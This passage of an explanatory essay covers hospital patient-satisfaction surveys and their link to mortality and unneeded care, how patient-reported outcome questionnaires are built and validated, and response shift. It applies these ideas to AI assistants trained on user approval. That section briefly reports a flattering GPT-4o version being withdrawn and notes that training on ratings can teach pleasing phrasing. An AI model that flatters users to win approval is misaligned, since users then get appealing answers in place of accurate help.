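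Medicare tied hospital payments to patient surveys in stages. From July 2007, most hospitals had to submit survey data to receive their full annual payment increase. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then tied payment to the scores themselves, starting with patients discharged in October 2012. Medicare held back 1 per cent of its hospital payments to fund performance bonuses, according to the company Garner Health. CMS (2012) based 30 per cent of each hospital's performance score on the survey and 70 per cent on clinical process, so the survey determined about 0.3 per cent of those payments. Medicare now holds back 2 per cent, according to *HCAHPS survey questions* (Johannes, 2026), and the survey counts for a quarter of the score, or about 0.5 per cent of payments. Hospitals earn points only for patients who choose the most favourable answer, so improving a patient's answer from "never" to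 "usually" earns nothing.

Critics feared that even these small sums would lead hospitals to put patients' satisfaction ahead of their health. They could cite a striking figure from a study of American adults published eight months before the payments began.

### More deaths among the most satisfied

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey in which people are interviewed repeatedly over two years. Their sample was 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the past year. In four questions, these adults reported how often doctors and other clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. In a fifth, they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues called the combined score satisfaction, as have most people in the later debate, although four of its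 five parts concern patients' experiences.

The researchers sorted people into four groups by their first-year scores and compared the care each group used in the second year. For the 36,428 people who had joined the survey by 2005, they also searched national death records up to the end of 2006. In total, 1,396 of these people died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

The most satisfied group had a death rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied group, with a margin of error from 5 to 53 per cent. They also had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission, their care cost 8.8 per cent more overall, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1 per cent more. They were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care. The two middle groups died at about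 the same rate as the least satisfied, so the risk of death didn't rise steadily with satisfaction.

Fenton and colleagues cautiously suggested that some doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, which then do harm. They acknowledged that people inclined to be satisfied might also seek care differently.

A more obvious explanation is that seriously ill people spend more time with their doctors and come to like them more. But Fenton and colleagues pointed out that the most satisfied group reported better health on average. When they left out everyone who rated their health as poor or had at least three chronic diseases, the gap in death rates grew to 44 per cent. Yet after they adjusted for other differences, people who called their health poor had 33 per cent higher odds of being in the most satisfied group than people who called it excellent.

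### Reanalysing the deaths

Hays thought the estimated effect was implausibly large because it made good experiences of care look more dangerous than some major chronic diseases. He, Xu and four others reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2015).

They first separated deaths that good medical care could have prevented, which made up only 21 per cent of the total, from those it could not, such as deaths from late-stage pancreatic cancer. Higher satisfaction was linked to 26 per cent higher mortality from unpreventable causes and 23 per cent higher mortality from preventable ones. Only the first link was statistically significant, but the second estimate rested on only about 270 deaths, so this is weak evidence that the two links differ. The link was just as strong where doctors could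 do little to change the outcome, which suggests that illness was affecting satisfaction. This doesn't rule out harm from treatment, since a needless operation can hasten a death that no doctor could have prevented.

Another problem was that Fenton and colleagues measured satisfaction only once, and more than half of the deaths came over two years later. By the second year, more than half of the respondents had moved to a different satisfaction group. If doctors were harming patients by pleasing them, those who stayed highly satisfied should have been especially at risk. But Hays reports that people in the top group in both years had a death rate only 9 per cent higher than people in the bottom group in both years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

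Finally, the reanalysis examined each of the five questions separately. People who said their doctors "always" spent enough time with them had 17 per cent higher mortality than everyone else. For the other four questions, the differences ranged from 2 per cent lower to 10 per cent higher, and none was statistically significant. Doctors tend to spend longer with patients who are very ill, so one would most expect the question about time to reflect illness. However, smaller differences were to be expected in this analysis, because comparing "always" with all other answers is a milder contrast than comparing the top quarter with the bottom.

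Fenton's group returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They studied 92,952 people and counted only deaths during the survey's two years, which largely dealt with the problem of timing. They found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting for age, income and similar characteristics. When they also adjusted for how people rated their own health, the most satisfied group had 57 per cent higher odds of dying. Adding smoking, chronic disease and use of care barely changed this. The link appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

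Jerant and colleagues argue that if hidden illness explained the link between satisfaction and death, adjusting for health should have weakened it. This argument depends on people rating their health accurately, and people who are easily contented may rate both their doctors and their own health generously. Among people who call their health "good", the most satisfied could then be sicker than the rest, and adjusting for self-rated health would produce a link with death even if their care was harmless. The same adjustment also made satisfaction look less favourable in *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival*, a study of lung cancer patients. Completely satisfied patients appeared to live longer, but that association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for self-rated health.

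This evidence is good reason not to treat a patient's satisfaction as a sign that their care is keeping them alive, though it doesn't establish that pleasing patients causes deaths.

### Why hospitals and patients can show opposite patterns

Most other research has linked good experiences with good care. In *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) concluded that better experiences go with closer adherence to treatment, safer hospitals and better clinical outcomes. Hays and three of his co-authors on the reanalysis also contributed to this review. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues, in which 77 per cent of results were positive, 22 per cent showed no association and under 1 per cent were negative. These percentages presumably count individual results, because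 1 per cent of 55 studies is less than one study. A study that tested many associations would therefore count many times.

The most recent review, *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective* (Addo, Mykletun and Olsen, 2026), is larger, covering 220 studies of hospital inpatients. All 61 studies that compared patients' experiences with their outcomes found mainly positive relationships. However, much of the review isn't about health, because it counts satisfaction, trust and loyalty as outcomes alongside deaths and falls. A patient who says the nurses listened will probably also say they were satisfied, and that agreement isn't evidence that they recovered.

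Some of the studies did use firmer outcomes. Sacks and colleagues found that hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had fewer deaths within 30 days of surgery and fewer minor complications. But Tevis and Kennedy found that hospitals that performed more surgery tended to get higher satisfaction scores than those that performed less, even though the busier hospitals had more complications, longer stays and more readmissions.

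Even if hospitals with more satisfied patients save more lives, the more satisfied patients within each hospital may not be more likely to survive. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 200 very ill patients and 800 who are less ill. Hospital A is better run, so its patients are more satisfied and less likely to die than Hospital B's. In both hospitals, staff spend more time with the very ill, who are therefore more satisfied than the other patients.

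| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients who are satisfied | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Less ill patients who are satisfied | 560 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Deaths among all patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |
| Deaths among satisfied patients | 25 of 740 (3.4%) | 29 of 540 (5.4%) |
| Deaths among dissatisfied patients | 5 of 260 (1.9%) | 17 of 460 (3.7%) |

The hospital with more satisfied patients has fewer deaths, but within each hospital, satisfied patients die at a higher rate than dissatisfied ones. A national survey that pooled all 2,000 patients would show that 4.2 per cent of the satisfied died, compared with 3.1 per cent of the dissatisfied, which is similar to the pattern Fenton and colleagues found. Yet satisfaction has no effect on survival in this example, because 10 per cent of very ill patients die in Hospital A and 15 per cent in Hospital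 B, whether or not they are satisfied. The difference between the hospitals comes from how well they are run, and the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied patients comes from how ill they are.

Comparisons between hospitals or places can mislead too. According to *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties*, counties whose clinics and hospitals had lower online ratings also had higher death rates. Worse care could explain this, or people in less healthy places may rate similar care more harshly. This is why CMS adjusts hospitals' scores for their mix of patients. CMS also warns, most recently in its *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), that the scores are meant for comparing hospitals and are unreliable for judging individual staff.

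### Whether patients reward treatment they do not need

Fenton's explanation depends on patients giving better ratings to doctors who give them what they want. Colds and bronchitis are a good test of this, because viruses cause most cases and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues examined 47,695 video consultations for these illnesses, each rated by the patient from one to five stars, in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (2024). They excluded patients with any other condition that might have justified an antibiotic.

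Patients who got an antibiotic had 2.56 times the odds of giving five stars compared with those who got no prescription. Patients prescribed something else, often a cough medicine or nasal spray, had 1.55 times the odds. Patients diagnosed with bronchitis also gave higher ratings than those diagnosed with an upper respiratory infection. Kambam and colleagues suggest that the more serious-sounding label may have made patients feel the doctor had taken their symptoms seriously.

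The effect was smaller than it sounds when expressed as odds. Doctors got five stars from 97.7 per cent of patients who received an antibiotic, 95.6 per cent of those who received another prescription and 92.4 per cent of those who received nothing. Kambam and colleagues doubt that the differences are meaningful, and point out that the practice trained its doctors to explain why antibiotics weren't needed. Those doctors prescribed far fewer antibiotics than doctors at other telemedicine services and still got excellent ratings. But the differences may still matter a good deal to a doctor whose employer ranks staff by stars. The average was 95.1 per cent, so a doctor could expect to score above it by giving everyone antibiotics and below it by prescribing nothing.

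*Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* (Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2022) found no such reward among American veterans who had visited a clinic with similar infections. In a mailed questionnaire that scored satisfaction from 18 to 90, those who had received an antibiotic averaged 67.7, against 66.9 for those who hadn't. Expectations made more difference. Among veterans who remembered their visit correctly and had received no antibiotic, those who had expected one scored 16.6 points lower than those who hadn't.

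The veterans' answers came much later than the telemedicine ratings. Some were recalling visits from more than two years earlier, and only 64 per cent of those who remembered getting an antibiotic had received one. The overall result may therefore reflect faded memories as much as indifference to antibiotics. Only a third of the people Staub and colleagues contacted took part, and the finding about expectations comes from a small subgroup. The two studies are compatible if patients resent a refusal mainly when they expected a prescription, and mainly soon afterwards. If so, doctors could protect their ratings either by prescribing or by changing what patients expect.

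Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, looked for the same effect across whole medical practices. They used Medicare claims to estimate how often the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians received unneeded care, such as scans for ordinary back pain and prostate cancer tests for men over 75. The ratings came from a separate, much smaller sample of the same clinicians' patients. Few people appeared in both samples, so a link could not arise just because individual patients who sought more care also admired doctors more.

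Patients at practices with the most unneeded care gave almost the same ratings as patients at practices with the least. Apart from waiting times, the largest gap between any two of ten groups was 0.058 on a 10-point scale. Waiting times were worse at practices with more unneeded care, perhaps because overstretched practices order a scan when they lack time for a conversation. These results count against the idea that doctors must provide wasteful care to be liked, although patients may choose doctors whose habits suit them. But patients didn't give lower ratings for wasteful care either, so someone relying on the ratings could not have told from them that thousands of people were getting scans and tests they didn't need.

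Patients may still be less satisfied when a doctor refuses a particular request, as Jerant and colleagues found in earlier work that they cite. This effect could be missing from a doctor's average rating if most patients never ask for anything unnecessary, or if doctors who often refuse are good at explaining why.

The fiercest argument has been about opioid painkillers. Until 2018, patients' answers about pain care affected how much hospitals were paid, and many clinicians thought this encouraged prescribing. Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, interviewed 23 doctors and nurses at six hospitals, and several blamed the payment policy. Speaking of patients who sought emergency care again and again, one nurse said, "For the sake of patient satisfaction scores, we give in". The clinicians also blamed standard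 orders for pain relief after surgery and pressure to send patients home. These interviews show what clinicians believe about prescribing, but they can't show how much the payments changed it.

In *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) studied a hospital that had limited opioids after keyhole hip surgery. The average prescription fell by 56.5 per cent, from the equivalent of about 33 tablets to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control was 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 after it. Only 25 patients had surgery under the new policy, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference, but there was no sign of the large drop in satisfaction that doctors might have feared.

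Both groups could be right, because doctors who believe their scores depend on opioids may prescribe more of them even when patients would have been just as satisfied with fewer. In January 2018, CMS replaced the survey's questions about pain management with questions about communication. It removed those as well in October 2019, after Congress passed a law on opioids.

### From doctors to AI assistants

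The evidence from hospitals gives some support for using satisfaction to choose between AI assistants, but less for using it to choose between answers from the same assistant. If people who use assistant A are happier than those who use assistant B, A may well be the better product, much as a well-liked hospital may be better run. But the answers people like most from A aren't necessarily the most useful ones. Training on approval depends on comparing answers from the same assistant, where an answer's appeal can outweigh its benefit.

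Differences in how ill patients are confound the medical comparisons, but this problem needn't affect AI training. When a rater compares two letters about the same deposit, the tenant's circumstances are the same for both, so a preference for one letter can't reflect an easier case. Thumbs-up clicks from different users can reflect differences between their cases, since people with hopeless cases may rate more harshly or be grateful for any help at all.

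A tenant whose assistant tells her that her claim is weak may, like a patient refused an antibiotic, rate the help lower partly because she hoped for a different answer. The telemedicine doctors kept their high ratings while prescribing sparingly, which suggests that honest answers need not be unpopular if they are explained well. A developer could therefore try to improve how an assistant explains bad news before concluding that users won't accept it.

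The pressure to please is much stronger for an AI than for a doctor. The typical doctor in Kambam and colleagues' study had 172 consultations in a year and, at the average rates, would have received about six ratings below five stars, which is very little to learn from. Doctors also have professional training and a licence to protect. A developer can train an assistant on ratings from a vast number of conversations and change how it answers everyone at once. Training can also give the assistant habits of phrasing that please people without anyone noticing them. But developers can reverse a mistake faster. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas CMS took until 2019 to remove the last pain questions from a survey that had affected payment since 2012.

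Doctors also learn more than AI developers do about what happens after a visit. A family doctor who prescribes a useless antibiotic may see the same patient the following week, still coughing. In Staub and colleagues' study, veterans who had received an antibiotic were more likely to call or come back within a week than those who had not, though they may have been sicker to begin with. An AI assistant's developer usually learns how things turned out only if the user returns and mentions it. In this respect an AI conversation most resembles a telemedicine visit, in which a patient talks to a stranger for nine minutes and rates them immediately afterwards.

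Trinh and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to assign some patients to be satisfied and others to be dissatisfied, so the medical studies mostly had to rely on surveys and records. With AI, researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable assistant and follow both groups, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. They would still need to ask the right questions afterwards, including whether the help had worked. Neither HCAHPS nor the five questions used in the mortality studies covered whether the treatment had worked.

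## How patient-reported outcome questionnaires are built

To find out whether a treatment worked, medical researchers use a different kind of questionnaire, the patient-reported outcome measure (PROM), in which patients report their own symptoms, functioning or quality of life, but not what they thought of their care. Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues (2020) reviewed 47 studies of such questionnaires in *How is the minimal clinically important difference established*, and the general-purpose one that came up most often was the EQ-5D. Its five questions cover walking, washing and dressing, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, people describe their health that day by choosing one of five answers to each question, from no problems to the most severe.

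Even with questions this plain, small choices of wording and timing can change what the answers mean. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, therefore asks for evidence that a questionnaire works before it relies on the scores. Its current, non-binding advice is in *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025). A companion document on interpreting the scores came out as a draft in April 2023, and *Update on FDA’s COA Qualification Program* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) still listed it as a draft. Europe's regulator, the EMA, is also working on the subject, and its *Reflection paper on patient experience data* (2025) was open for public comment until January 2026.

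### From interviews to questions

Developers first decide exactly what they want to measure, in which people and for what kind of study. "Quality of life with chronic pain" is too vague, because pain may also cause fatigue and keep someone from seeing friends, and a drug could improve one of these without the others. The FDA advises companies to identify the main effects of a disease that matter to patients, and to treat the knock-on effects separately. To do this, companies need to interview patients or run focus groups with them, since doctors may not know which effects patients mind most. They should also look for an existing questionnaire before writing a new one.

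The next decision is who should answer. Only the patient knows how badly something itches, so the FDA strongly discourages asking a parent or carer to guess. If the patient is a baby, the parent can report behavior they can see, such as how often the child has scratched since waking up. This only partly solves the problem of recipients who can't speak for themselves, because it measures scratching rather than itching. Researchers still need evidence that the two are correlated.

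Each question should ask about one thing. Someone who is exhausted but not in pain can't give a good answer to "How much pain and tiredness have you had?" The possible answers shouldn't overlap, and each step between them should mark a real difference, as in none, mild, moderate and severe, which developers might score from 0 to 3. The question should also state the period it covers, such as the past 24 hours or the past seven days. A short period is easier to remember, but researchers then have to ask more often. The FDA warns that changing the period from one day to seven may in effect create a new questionnaire, with scores that aren't comparable to the old ones.

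Developers then test the draft in cognitive interviews, in which people answer the questions and explain how they understood each one and chose their answer. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* (Kwon, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an invented lung cancer patient, Bill, who reports moderate difficulty with "vigorous activity". His doctor's more active patients take that to mean running, but Bill meant walking round his neighbourhood without losing his breath. A doctor who didn't ask could overestimate his fitness and choose a treatment that was too aggressive for him. Interviews should include people with a range of reading and number skills, because a question that is clear to graduates may confuse others.

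Developers also have to justify adding the answers together. If every question reflects one underlying thing, such as how well someone's legs work, the answers should correlate. People who struggle with stairs, for example, should also tend to struggle with long walks. Other questionnaires define what they measure by listing its parts. A score for daily living might combine washing, dressing and eating. Those answers don't have to correlate, but developers must decide how much each one counts. If they weight the answers equally, the FDA suggests supporting that choice with evidence that patients find the activities equally important.

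Questionnaire designers also need a rule for missing answers. Suppose someone reports little difficulty getting out of a chair or crossing a room, but skips the questions about walking and jogging several blocks. Filling the gaps with the average of their other answers would score them as having little difficulty jogging, even if they can't jog at all.

### Reliability, validity and sensitivity to change

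A questionnaire is reliable if people whose condition hasn't changed get nearly the same score each time. Researchers usually test this by giving it twice to people who are stable, often a week or two apart, so that they have time to forget their first answers but their health is unlikely to change. The result is a number from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.9 means that random error accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Researchers often report how well people's answers to different questions agree at a single sitting, which is quicker to measure, but the FDA says this may not be enough by itself.

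A reliable questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. One meant to measure pain could give very steady scores while mostly measuring how cheerful people are. Validity concerns whether the evidence supports interpreting the scores as the developers intend. To test this, developers can predict how the scores should relate to other measurements, then check. In FDA's example, patients report how well they manage activities that use their legs, and researchers also measure their walking capacity, leg strength and walking speed. The researchers should expect a moderate link between the reports and each test, because daily activities also depend on people's homes and routines, and a strong walker may live up four flights of stairs. Developers can also compare groups that ought to differ, such as people with mild and severe disease. FDA advises against forming these groups just by splitting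 a sample at its median or into quarters, since the resulting groups may not be clinically distinct.

Expectations can distort the scores of even a well-made questionnaire. Patients who know they are taking the new drug may report feeling better because they expect to, so researchers running drug trials try to hide who is taking it. Researchers studying AI assistants can hide which version someone is using, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they compared unlabelled AIs, but they can hardly hide whether someone had an AI to talk to.

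A questionnaire also has to detect changes in health. One that covers only walking and dressing will miss a runner's recovery from a sore knee if the runner could already do both without trouble. The same improvement can also change scores by different amounts, depending on where patients start on the scale. In *Effect of present state bias on minimal important change estimates*, Terluin, Fromy and colleagues (2024) simulated patients answering ten questions before and after treatment. A fixed improvement in health raised the score by an average of 3.3 points in groups that started in the middle of the scale, but only 2.6 points in groups that started high, because many of those patients were already close to the maximum.

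All this takes time, and FDA recommends doing it before a drug's main trial, while the questionnaire can still be fixed. Developers can also ask the agency to approve a measure for general use in a particular setting. According to Reasner and colleagues, the three stages of review have time frames of three, six and ten months, not counting the research in between. At the end of 2025 the approval programme had 67 projects, 42 of them PROMs, but had received only two full applications that year.

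### How large a change matters

A large enough trial can detect an average improvement of half a point on a 100-point scale, which patients might never notice. Researchers therefore look for the minimal important change, the smallest change in score that patients consider important. The original definition, which Mouelhi and colleagues trace to Jaeschke, also required the difference to be large enough to justify changing the patient's treatment, assuming no serious side effects or excessive cost.

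The main way to find this number is the anchor method, which compares scores with something easier to interpret, usually the patient's own statement of how they have changed. In a typical version, given by Terluin and colleagues, patients rate their overall change since starting the medication by choosing one of five answers: "Much worse, A little worse, No change, A little better, Much better". Suppose 200 patients fill in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 before and after treatment, and answer this question at the end (the numbers are invented).

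| Patient's own statement | Number of patients | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 40 | +12 |
| A little better | 60 | +5 |
| No change | 70 | +1 |
| A little worse | 20 | −4 |
| Much worse | 10 | −9 |

The oldest version of the method defines the minimal important change as the average change among people who said they were a little better, which here is 5 points. It is easy to calculate and explain, and it lets patients decide what counts. But some people in that group improved by well over the minimum, so their average may not be the smallest change that matters. Patients may also have hoped to be more than a little better, particularly after an operation.

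The anchor depends on memory too. People may not recall how they felt at the start and may lean on how they feel now, which researchers call present state bias. Terluin and colleagues tested several methods on 3,240 simulated groups of patients, for which they knew the right answer. The simple average was biased, though for reasons other than present state bias. The best methods fitted statistical models to the patients' statements and questionnaire answers together, and recovered the right answer however strong the present state bias was. Researchers can also ask people how severe their symptoms are at the start and again at the end, so that nobody has to remember, but researchers then need evidence that a move from, say, "moderate" to "mild" matters to patients.

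Some researchers use a fraction of the spread in scores instead of an anchor. Mouelhi and colleagues found that the usual choices were 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 standard deviations, or one standard error of measurement, which estimates the random error in a single score. For a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, these rules give 2, 3, 5 and 3.2 points, all without consulting patients. In its 2023 draft, FDA considers such figures insufficient on their own. It recommends using several anchors and reporting a range, and points out that any cut-off will be wrong for some patients.

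Published thresholds deserve some suspicion. Barbosa-Silva, Calixtre and colleagues (2024), in *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, searched for thresholds used in research on urinary incontinence in women. They found 12 studies covering 13 questionnaires, and rated every anchor-based threshold as having low credibility. Their standard was strict, since one bad mark was enough for a low rating. But most of these thresholds had a basic fault, because the researchers who set them hadn't used the smallest improvement that patients reported.

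### Groups and individuals

Even a well-founded threshold may be too small to detect in one person. The standard error of measurement is

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, that is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its random error is larger by a factor of √2, at about 4.5 points. Random error alone will keep 95 per cent of unchanged people within 1.96 times that figure:

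$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 3.2 \approx 8.8.$$

In this example, the smallest detectable change is 8.8 points and the minimal important change is 5. A person whose score rises by 5 points may have improved by an amount that matters to her, or may not have improved at all. About 13 in 100 people whose health stayed the same would show a rise of at least 5 points by chance. Among people who had truly improved by 5 points, only about 20 in 100 would show a rise of 8.8 or more.

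Averages are much steadier than individual scores because random errors in different people's scores tend to cancel out. If 100 people take part and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 10, the average change has a margin of error of about 2 points. An average improvement of 5 is well outside that margin, although nobody could say with confidence which of the 100 had improved.

Researchers who need an answer about one person can improve the questionnaire or use it more often. Its reliability would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.97 to reduce the smallest detectable change to 5 points. Giving the questionnaire four times before the help and four times after would reduce it to 4.4 points, if the errors were independent. Repetition doesn't remove errors that shift every answer in the same direction, such as those caused by a wish to seem grateful.

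An average effect smaller than the minimal important change can still matter. Suppose people who got some help improved by 3 points on average and those who didn't stayed the same, with individual changes again spread around those averages with a standard deviation of 10. About 42 per cent of the first group would gain at least 5 points, compared with 31 per cent of the second. Those 11 extra people in every 100 could make the help well worth having if it is cheap.

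### Letting people choose what to measure

A standard questionnaire suits a trial where everyone has the same disease, but people bring such varied problems to a general-purpose AI that any fixed list of questions will be irrelevant to most of them. If an AI helped someone recover a deposit, the EQ-5D would hardly register it, except perhaps as a little less anxiety. Some medical questionnaires avoid this problem by letting each person choose which areas of life the score covers. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them.

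In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL, people name the five areas that matter most to their quality of life. They mark how well each is going on a line from worst possible to best possible, then divide 100 points between the five to show their relative importance, often by adjusting the slices of a pie chart. The overall score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

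where $x_i$ is the rating for an area and $w_i$ is its share of the points.

The Patient-Generated Index focuses more on the illness. People name up to five areas of life that their condition affects, plus one area unrelated to it, and rate each from 0 to 10. They then divide 12 tokens among the areas, giving more to those where they most need improvement. The score again multiplies each rating by its share of the tokens and adds the results. These weights differ from weights based on importance, since someone may value her family above everything but give it few tokens because things are going well at home.

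Suppose the tenant fills in the SEIQoL during her dispute, with each rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Area | Rating | Points | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 80 | 30 | 24.0 |
| Health | 60 | 20 | 12.0 |
| Work | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Money | 20 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Home | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 52.5 |

If the deposit comes back and her rating for money rises to 60, her score goes up by 10 points. Another tenant who assigned only 5 points to money would gain 2 from the same rise. This difference is deliberate, because money matters less to the second tenant, but it makes scores harder to compare. A company that saw a gain of 10 points among users of one assistant and 2 among users of another couldn't tell whether the first assistant gave better help or its users had more urgent money problems. Assigning people to the assistants at random would largely solve that,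 since the two groups' priorities would be similar on average. It would still be hard to say what had improved, which is one of the FDA's main reservations about personalised scores.

When checking an AI's help, it may be better to ask about the particular problem than about life as a whole. In Goal Attainment Scaling, another method that FDA discusses, people set a fixed number of personal goals before treatment, such as working in the garden, and later report how far they got with each. A tenant's goals might be to get her money back and stay on good terms with the landlord. This works only if she sets them before the assistant can talk her into easier ones. Even then, people may choose goals that no help could achieve, or change their minds about what matters, and the goals won't cover any new problem that the help creates.

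The FDA therefore also recommends asking everyone the same standard questions. Its guidance on migraine drugs combines the two approaches by requiring a drug to get rid of the headache within two hours and to improve whichever other symptom bothers the patient most. A trial of an AI assistant could likewise ask each person about their own goal and ask everyone about money lost, time spent and distress.

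### Questions for the tenant

"Was this helpful?" fails most of these tests. It leaves the kind of help undefined, so one tenant may rate the tone of the letter and another how quickly it arrived. Like a thumbs-up, it also comes too early for the tenant to judge what difference the assistant made. Three questions asked six weeks later would be more informative, but each would need some testing first.

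| Question six weeks later | What to test before relying on it |
|---|---|
| How much of your deposit has your landlord paid back so far? | Whether tenants treat agreed deductions in the same way, and whether their answers match payment records |
| In the past seven days, how many hours have you spent on the dispute? | Whether they count time spent talking to the assistant or worrying, and whether their answers match a diary |
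| In the past seven days, how stressed have you felt about the dispute: not at all, mildly, moderately or severely? | Whether answers stay steady when nothing has happened, and whether they improve when the money arrives |

The question about the deposit needs the least work. Readers can interpret an amount of money without an anchor, and a bank statement can confirm the answer. The question about hours covers only the past week because few people could add up the time they spent on letters and phone calls over six weeks. Researchers who want a total would have to ask every week.

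A question about stress needs full testing. Researchers could ask it twice, a few days apart, of tenants who had heard nothing from their landlords in between, to check that the answers stay similar. They could also check that tenants facing a court date report more stress than those who have settled, and that the answers correlate with scores on an established stress questionnaire. They should also ask about stress before the assistant gives any advice, because "moderately stressed" may be an improvement for someone who started out severely stressed.

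Before any of this, the researchers would need to interview tenants, who might raise something that none of the three questions covers, such as whether the old landlord will still give them a reference. They would also have to justify six weeks. A landlord can answer a letter in that time, but a dispute that goes to court could take much longer, and the survey would then count a tenant who eventually wins as one who got nothing. Deposit, hours and stress don't reflect one underlying quantity, so high agreement between them wouldn't show that the questionnaire is good, and the researchers would have to justify the weights used in any single total.

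## How people misreport whether they were helped

A bank statement can show whether a tenant got her deposit back, but only she can report how stressed she feels. Her answers can mislead even if the question is well written and she tries to answer honestly. Her idea of severe stress may have changed, she may have forgotten how she felt at the start, or she may be reluctant to say that nothing improved. These errors can make the help look better than it was or hide a real benefit.

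### Changed standards

Bill, the invented cancer patient in Kwon and colleagues' paper, rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. That looks like a 3-point improvement, but he keeps mentioning discomfort, so his doctor asks about the scores. Seeing them side by side, Bill decides he should have rated the earlier pain a 6. By his present standards he has improved by only 1 point, and he gladly accepts a referral to a pain specialist.

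Researchers call this response shift, a change in what a person's self-rating means. Bill's kind is recalibration, a change in someone's internal standard. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a person who rates chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, then has the severe pain of renal colic and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3. Another kind is reprioritisation, a change in what matters to someone. After a car crash that permanently limits their movement, a person may care more about friendships and less about physical abilities. A third kind is reconceptualisation, a change in what someone understands the concept being rated to mean, as when a person who has been depressed starts to think of exhaustion as part of mental health.

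Only some of these changes are errors. The fall from 5 to 3 is misleading because the back hurts as much as before, but the crash survivor who now says life is good may be right. Vanier and colleagues say that response shift occurs whenever a change in what the researchers meant to measure doesn't fully explain a change in scores. So researchers have to decide whether they are measuring pain or contentment before they can say whether a score is wrong.

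*Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 interview studies of patients that show how this happens. In one, 54 per cent of patients who had received stem cell transplants had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some called their own good for their age or considering what they had been through. In another, men treated for prostate cancer ignored urinary and sexual problems when rating their general health because they didn't think of them as health problems. They readily described these problems when interviewers asked about them, so a specific question would have avoided the misunderstanding.

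Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift, and 130 found it. But most of these studies ran many tests, and only 16.3 per cent of the 4,868 tests detected it. Recalibration typically shifted scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, while the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, recalibration would shift scores by 2 or 3 points, about as much as some researchers accept as a minimal important change. The shifts varied widely, and the review recorded their size without their direction, so the results don't show that response shift usually makes treatment look better.

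Response shift, a change in what a patient means by quality of life, can also make treatment look worse, because people who recover may start to expect more. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* gives an example from patients with no natural teeth, who filled in the SEIQoL, a questionnaire on which they chose the areas of life that mattered most to them. If a patient chose different areas three months later, the researchers took this as a sign that the patient's idea of quality of life had changed.

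### Asking people to re-rate the past

The usual check for recalibration is the then-test, which asks people after being helped to rate again how they were beforehand. Vanier and colleagues trace it to a 1979 evaluation by Howard and others of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the training, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard's team suspected that the training had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. People who rate their past and present selves in one sitting should apply the same standard to both, so the difference between the ratings should show how much they really changed.

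However, the then-test relies on memory. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, studied 101 older patients in an Australian hospital, who typically stayed for over five weeks. The patients rated their health from 0 to 100 on admission and again just before they went home. They then looked back and re-rated how healthy they had been on admission. Finally, they tried to recall the score they had originally given.

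| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health on discharge | 72.5 |
| Health on admission, re-rated at discharge | 45.7 |
| The admission score that patients thought they had given | 47.5 |

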